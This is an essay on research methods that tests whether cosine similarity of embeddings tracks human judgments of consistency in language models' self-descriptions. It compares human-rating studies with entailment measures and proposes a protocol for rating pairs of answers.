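The most direct test of whether a similarity score measures stability is to have people rate how well pairs of self-descriptions agree. If the score works, pairs with higher cosine similarity should get higher ratings. Prestes ran this test in 2026 and found almost no relationship between similarity and ratings.

### Eighty pairs of self-descriptions

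Prestes asked five open models (1 to 7 billion parameters) 21 questions about themselves, covering identity, consciousness, memory, agency, embodiment, morality and introspection. Each model answered each question ten times at each of three temperatures, which gave 3,150 answers. He selected 80 pairs, each made of two answers by the same model to the same question, and ten people rated every pair from 1 (strongly inconsistent) to 5 (fully consistent). He told them to judge only how consistently the model described itself, and to ignore factual accuracy, writing quality and fluency.

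He then compared each pair's average rating with cosine similarity under all-MiniLM-L6, the overlap between the two texts, and measures from an entailment classifier. The classifier labels each pair as entailing, contradictory or neutral. For instance, "I have no feelings or preferences" entails "I have no preferences".

| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | 0.070 | 0.535 |
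| Cosine similarity | 0.081 | 0.476 |
| Absence of contradiction | 0.705 | below 0.001 |
| Entailment | 0.797 | below 0.001 |

A rank correlation is 1 if the measure and the raters put the pairs in the same order and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The p-value for cosine similarity means that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong almost half the time.

*Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) had already tried entailment and contradiction as measures of agreement between a model's answers. A follow-up, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023), describes consistency as narrower than similarity, with more emphasis on whether the facts match.

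The distinction between similarity and consistency probably explains much of the table. Similar answers can contradict each other, which is hard to detect because encoders have limited sensitivity to negation. Consistent answers can also differ in content. If one answer is about the model keeping no memories between conversations and another is about it having learned from text, they don't conflict, but an encoder may place them fairly far apart.

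### How strong is the evidence?

Careless or confused raters don't explain the near-zero correlation. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.928, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 means no noise. With that much noise, even a perfect measure could reach a correlation of only √0.928, or about 0.96. Correcting for the noise raises the correlation for cosine similarity from 0.081 to 0.084.

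Sampling error matters more. With 80 pairs, the 95% interval for the cosine correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.30, so a weak positive relationship is possible. Even a correlation of 0.30 would account for only 9% of the variation in the ranks. The interval for entailment is about 0.70 to 0.87, far above the one for cosine similarity. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because the 80 pairs came from only 17 questions and five models, so they are not fully independent.

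It is less clear whether entailment is better than the absence of contradiction. Their correlations with the ratings were almost identical (0.631 and 0.635) when calculated from the values instead of the ranks.

Prestes chose a mix of clearly consistent, clearly inconsistent and intermediate pairs. Including many clear cases usually strengthens correlations, so entailment's correlation of 0.797 may be lower on randomly chosen pairs. The same selection should have strengthened the correlation for cosine similarity too, unless the inconsistent pairs he chose were worded alike. He doesn't explain how he identified the clear cases.

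The test also concerns single pairs, whereas researchers usually report averages over many pairs. Prestes published average similarity and average logical consistency (the share of pairs that the classifier did not label contradictory) for each model on each of the seven subjects at a temperature of 0.7. Across these 35 combinations, the two averages correlate at about 0.70, so average cosine similarity may be more informative than the single-pair result suggests. However, the consistency figures came from the classifier, not people. A small model that keeps inventing new identities could also score low on both measures, which would raise the correlation even if cosine similarity were poor at detecting subtler disagreements.

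There are several reasons not to generalize from this study to current chatbots:

- The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. OpenChat and TinyLlama often made up biographies or roles for themselves, which leading chatbots rarely do when asked what they are.
- Prestes tested one small encoder. A larger one might have done better.
- He capped answers at 100 tokens, which may have cut off specific claims that came later.
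- It is one author's preprint, with one set of raters.

The classifier's success might not carry over to current chatbots either. Two invented biographies conflict in obvious ways, but current chatbots' self-descriptions more often differ in how strongly they hedge, which is harder to classify.

### When the two measures move in opposite directions

Prestes also reports how similarity and logical consistency changed with temperature:

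| Model | Similarity at 0.2 | at 0.7 | at 1.0 | Consistency at 0.2 | at 0.7 | at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 0.650 | 0.451 | 0.415 | 0.808 | 0.681 | 0.657 |
| Hermes 3 | 0.706 | 0.565 | 0.523 | 0.847 | 0.808 | 0.799 |
| StableLM Zephyr | 0.848 | 0.720 | 0.685 | 0.838 | 0.909 | 0.920 |
| Mistral | 0.817 | 0.702 | 0.698 | 0.868 | 0.786 | 0.773 |
| OpenChat | 0.716 | 0.532 | 0.534 | 0.707 | 0.686 | 0.715 |

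Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made every model's answers less similar. Logical consistency fell for three models and barely changed for OpenChat. For StableLM Zephyr it rose from 0.838 to 0.920, while similarity fell from 0.848 to 0.685. A researcher would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether StableLM's self-descriptions had become more stable, depending on whether they used only cosine scores or only contradiction rates.

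When Prestes read the answers, he found that StableLM often changed persona even when its contradiction rate was low. Logical consistency counts every pair of answers that don't contradict each other as consistent, including pairs that make unrelated claims. A model can therefore score higher if its answers are about something different each time. It is better to report the shares of pairs that the classifier labels entailing, neutral and contradictory, because a high neutral share would reveal this problem.

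The models' ranking also depends on the measure. At a temperature of 0.2, OpenChat's answers were more similar to each other than TinyLlama's were (0.716 against 0.650), but they contradicted each other more often.

### Ratings of ordinary chatbot answers

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (November 2026) found a stronger relationship, though on different material. The researchers used 90 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, such as for a joke or an example from graph theory. They chose pairs from across the range of cosine similarity under Qwen3-Embedding-8B, leaving out the most extreme 5% at each end. They also edited some answers to vary the layout without changing the content.

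Three of the eight participants rated each pair. In the first round, they gave one rating, from 1 to 5, for overall similarity. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they say it). The researchers compared these ratings with 25 measures, including cosine similarity. The table shows some of these measures, along with a style encoder they added for reference.

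| Measure | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of whole answers | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.140 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.593 | 0.606 | 0.263 |
| Overlap in short word sequences (BLEU) | 0.608 | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| Whether both or neither use lists | 0.205 | 0.161 | 0.590 |
| How close the answers are in length | 0.196 | 0.217 | 0.412 |
| Style encoder | 0.554 | 0.415 | 0.509 |

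Cosine similarity correlated moderately with the meaning ratings and hardly at all with form, which suggests that this encoder's score does not mainly measure layout. But the style encoder's score correlated just as closely with the meaning ratings, at 0.415. Texts that say the same thing often resemble each other in other ways too, so a correlation of about 0.4 with meaning ratings is weak evidence that an encoder has captured the claims.

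The researchers also compared cosine similarity with the other measures on a larger set of 500 pairs. Cosine similarity correlated at 0.63 to 0.65 with sentence matching and word overlap, and at about 0.53 with similarity in grammar. It had almost no correlation with closeness in length (0.075) or with whether both or neither answer used headings (−0.020). Two other encoders gave broadly similar results.

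These low figures don't contradict the earlier findings about length, because they measure whether two answers of *equal* length get a higher score, whereas Liu and Shu tested whether two *long* answers do.

Shared wording could explain much of the link between cosine similarity and meaning. A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities would follow each other if a third stayed constant. With *s* for cosine similarity, *m* for the meaning rating and *w* for word overlap, it is

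$$r_{sm \cdot w} = \frac{r_{sm} - r_{sw}\,r_{mw}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sw}^2)(1 - r_{mw}^2)}}$$

The published correlations are 0.417 for *s* and *m*, 0.633 for *s* and *w*, and 0.538 for *m* and *w*. With word overlap held constant, the formula gives a correlation of 0.12 between cosine similarity and meaning, so most of the relationship disappears. If we hold cosine similarity constant instead, word overlap still has a correlation of 0.39 with meaning. Both estimates are rough because the 0.633 comes from the larger set of pairs. The 0.12 may also be too low, since answers that agree naturally share words.

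### Why the results differ

In both studies, a measure that compares specific statements matched human judgments better than the cosine similarity of whole answers did. The cosine's correlation with human judgments was 0.417 in one study and 0.081 in the other. If the true correlations were equal, sampling error would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the gap between the studies. The raters in the November study agreed less about meaning than Prestes's raters did. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.329, compared with 0.553 for Prestes's raters. With only three ratings per pair, this noise probably lowered the November study's correlation with meaning from roughly 0.5 to 0.417, so correcting for it would widen the gap.

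A more likely explanation is that the raters answered different questions. In the November study, they judged how similar two answers were, which is close to what encoders are trained to measure. Prestes asked whether two self-descriptions were compatible. Two jokes about different animals are dissimilar but compatible, while "I am self-aware" and "I am not self-aware" are similar in wording but incompatible.

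The results for word overlap fit this explanation. Overlap correlated with human judgments of meaning at 0.538 in the November study, but with judgments of consistency at only 0.070 in Prestes's, although the two studies computed overlap differently. The November study also used a much larger encoder, so the question raters answered and the encoder may both have contributed to the difference in the embedding results.

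A third study had a more favorable result for embeddings. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, had eleven people label 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or meaningfully different. The distance between embeddings correlated at 0.78 with the majority label. But two of the three methods for producing the pairs involved asking the model for variety that suited the task, which probably made many of the differences obvious.

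The correlation was weakest, at 0.43, for questions with a single correct answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest. For these questions, people only had to notice whether the answer had changed, and they agreed 99% of the time. This is the study's closest case to checking whether two self-descriptions take the same position, though the result rests on only 15 pairs.

### What standard similarity tests reward

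Developers usually test encoders on human-rated sentence pairs, as Reimers and Gurevych did. The seven data sets listed in *ReverseEOL* (2026) all use ratings from 0 to 5. An encoder's result is the rank correlation between its cosine similarities and those ratings. The encoders in both rating studies do well on the most common of these tests, the STS Benchmark. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 0.82 for all-MiniLM-L6 on 1,379 pairs, and *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) reports 0.934 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

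| Encoder | Sentence pairs in the STS Benchmark | Chatbot answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.93 | 0.42 (meaning of open-ended answers) |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.82 | 0.08 (consistency of self-descriptions) |

An encoder can do well on the benchmark largely by recognizing whether two texts share a subject, because some of the pairs are about unrelated things and others are near-paraphrases. Repeated answers to one question all have much the same subject, so raters have to judge them by what they claim.

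A simple model shows how large the drop can be. Suppose a human rating is the sum of two independent parts, agreement in subject with a variance of 4 and agreement in position with a variance of 1. The encoder's score reflects only the subject, plus unrelated noise with a variance of 1. Its correlation with the ratings is

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4+1}\,\sqrt{4+1}} = 0.80$$

Among answers to a single question, the subject no longer varies, so the score is only noise and the ratings depend only on position. The correlation is therefore 0, even though the encoder is the same.

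Real encoders respond somewhat to position, so the model exaggerates the drop, but other comparisons show similar drops. In *Neural Embeddings for Text* (2022), all-MiniLM-L6 reached 0.820 on similar sentence pairs but only 0.176 against experts' ratings of the factual consistency of 1,700 summaries. *Dynamics of collective minds in online communities* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.50 between human similarity ratings and the cosines of BERT embeddings for pairs of online comments.

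Benchmark results also depend partly on how the test sentences are worded. *PTEB* (2025) had language models paraphrase these sentences, and every encoder's average score fell, by up to about 5%. On one data set, the average drop was more than 10 points.

For the same reason, a researcher can't use a benchmark's scale to interpret self-descriptions. In the STS Benchmark, pairs with a cosine of 0.6 to 0.7 under all-MiniLM-L6 had a median human score of 0.60 out of 1, which *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* describes as meaning that the two texts are roughly equivalent but have important differences. But in a simulated forum discussion, comments reached a cosine of 0.72 or 0.73 when they merely shared words such as "creators" and "government".

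### A protocol for rating self-descriptions

A study that relies on cosine similarity should check it on a sample of its own answers. The following procedure would take about 200 pairs:

1. **Sample pairs across the range of scores.** With twenty questions and twenty answers to each, divide each question's 190 pairs into fifths by cosine similarity and draw two pairs from each fifth. Use each answer in as few pairs as possible.
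2. **Ask for ratings of the claims.** Show raters the question and both answers, in random order and without the model's name or the score. Tell them to ignore tone, layout, length and factual accuracy.
3. **Collect separate ratings of style.** Other people should rate how alike the answers are in politeness, layout and sentence structure, ignoring what they claim.
4. **Measure agreement between raters**, separately for claims and style.
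5. **Correlate the score with both sets of ratings within questions**, then repeat with length and shared wording held constant.
6. **Run an entailment classifier on the same pairs** and compare its correlation with the claim ratings.

Sampling by score is better than choosing pairs that look consistent or inconsistent, because it doesn't depend on the researcher's judgment of the answers. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used a similar design, with 40 pairs from each fifth of the range, though its raters were two language models rather than people. With 200 pairs, a correlation of 0.30 has a margin of error of about ±0.13.

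The claim scale needs clear definitions, especially for pairs that neither agree nor conflict. One possibility is:

| Rating | Definition | Example for a question about preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claims contradict each other | "I have preferences" / "I have no preferences" |
| 2 | The claims differ in strength or partly conflict | "I have preferences" / "I can't know whether I do" |
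| 3 | The claims are different but compatible | "I like writing poems" / "I like short tasks" |
| 4 | The main claim is the same but details differ | "I like writing poems" / "I like writing poems, especially sonnets" |
| 5 | All the claims are the same | "I have no preferences" / "No task appeals to me more than another" |

*Estimating LLM Consistency* used a six-point scale, which has no middle value. A middle value is useful for self-descriptions because they often make claims that are different but compatible. Raters also need to know that a hedge counts as part of a claim when it changes the claim's strength. Raters who treat "I might have preferences" as a more polite way to say "I have preferences" will miss the differences the study is meant to detect.

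The number of raters depends on how well they agree. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

A single rating in Prestes's study had a reliability of 0.564, so averaging three raters would have raised it to about 0.80, and averaging five to about 0.87. If we use the alpha of 0.329 from the November study as a rough estimate of single-rating reliability, three raters give 0.60 and ten give 0.83. A pilot with twenty or thirty pairs would show which case applies. Low agreement can also come from unclear instructions, which adding raters won't fix.

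Pooling pairs from different questions can hide a relationship between similarity scores and human ratings, or create a false one. Suppose two pairs of answers about the model's name have cosines of 0.85 and 0.90 and ratings of 1 and 2, while two pairs about its favorite tasks have cosines of 0.60 and 0.65 and ratings of 4 and 5. Within each question, the more similar pair gets the higher rating, but across all four pairs the correlation is strongly negative. In Prestes's data at a temperature of 0.7, average similarity varied by question type, from about 0.45 for identity to 0.72 for introspection. Ranking the pairs within each question, once by score and once by rating, and then correlating the ranks avoids this problem. A bootstrap that resamples whole questions gives a confidence interval for the correlation.

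For step 5, the partial correlation formula above handles one control at a time, while a regression on ranks can include both length and shared wording. Length needs two variables, the average length of the two answers and the difference in their lengths. The result with controls is again a cautious estimate. If adding the controls lowers the correlation only from 0.45 to 0.40, length and wording explain little of it. If the correlation drops to 0.05, the encoder adds almost nothing to a word count and an overlap measure.

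The entailment classifier is included for comparison and does not replace the raters. The one Frias tried performed close to chance on separately written texts. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used such a classifier to read an AI judge's written explanation and infer which answer the judge had preferred. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the classifier identified that verdict less often than human readers did, which made the judges look less consistent than they were.

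A language model with detailed instructions is another option. Jain and colleagues told three models which kinds of difference matter for each task, and the models' judgments correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the human majority.

### When the score follows style more closely than claims

If the score correlates at 0.50 with the style ratings and at 0.20 with the claim ratings, it mainly measures how uniformly the chatbot writes. A researcher who then calls it a measure of stability will mislead readers.

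Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher should check whether the claim ratings are noisier than the style ratings. In the November study, alpha was 0.606 for form but 0.329 for meaning. With three raters per pair, the averaged ratings would have reliabilities of about 0.82 and 0.60. A score whose true correlation with both is 0.50 would then show correlations of 0.45 with form and 0.39 with meaning. Noise alone can therefore produce a small gap in favor of style, but not one as large as 0.50 against 0.20.

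Style and claims can also be correlated. For example, a chatbot may deny having feelings in a formal tone and claim to have them in a casual one. Partial correlations also help here by showing whether the score still tracks similarity in claims when similarity in style is held constant, and vice versa.

If the score mostly reflects style, the researcher can recompute it on content-only spans and compare it with the same ratings, without asking raters to do more work. If the new score reflects the claims better, the stock wording was probably the problem. If it reflects neither, the researcher should stop using that encoder to measure stability and report entailment scores or counts of positions instead.

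A score can also track claims better than style and still be a poor measure of claims. In the November study, cosine similarity correlated more strongly with meaning than with form, but left most of the variation in the meaning ratings unexplained.

### Raters can be swayed by style too

People may rate two answers as more consistent because both are fluent or have the same layout. If the similarity score also responds to those features, it will agree with the ratings for reasons unrelated to consistency and will seem better than it is.

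The November study tested this on three pairs with low cosine similarity. The researchers edited both answers in each pair to include headings, bullet points, emphasis, and stock openings and closings. All eight people then rated the edited pairs.

| Average rating | Three pairs with matching layout | Ordinary pairs with low cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 3.92 | 2.72 |
| Meaning | 2.08 | 2.62 |
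| Overall | 2.42 | 2.13 |

The pairs with matching layout got lower ratings for meaning but slightly higher ratings overall, so layout seems to have influenced people's general impression. It showed no sign of raising the meaning ratings, which supports asking about claims separately. These results are suggestive at best, because there were only three pairs.

For a larger test, the researcher can write pairs of answers, some that agree and some that contradict each other, and make two versions of each pair. Both answers have the same polished style in one version and different styles in the other. Different raters see each version, so nobody can compare them. If contradictory pairs get an average claim rating of 2.1 when the styles match and 1.5 when they differ, matching the styles raises the rating by 0.6 points. To test the effect of fluency in the same way, the researcher can rewrite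 both answers in plain, slightly clumsy prose.

Repeated and identical pairs show whether raters are paying attention, but they can't detect this kind of bias, because a rater who is always impressed by fluent prose would pass both checks. In the November study, raters gave the highest possible score in 46 of 48 judgments of identical answers, and their ratings of repeated pairs never changed by more than one point.

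If style sways the raters, they can work from a neutral list of each answer's claims instead of the original text. They can also classify each answer's position separately, so that no rater has to form a general impression of a pair.
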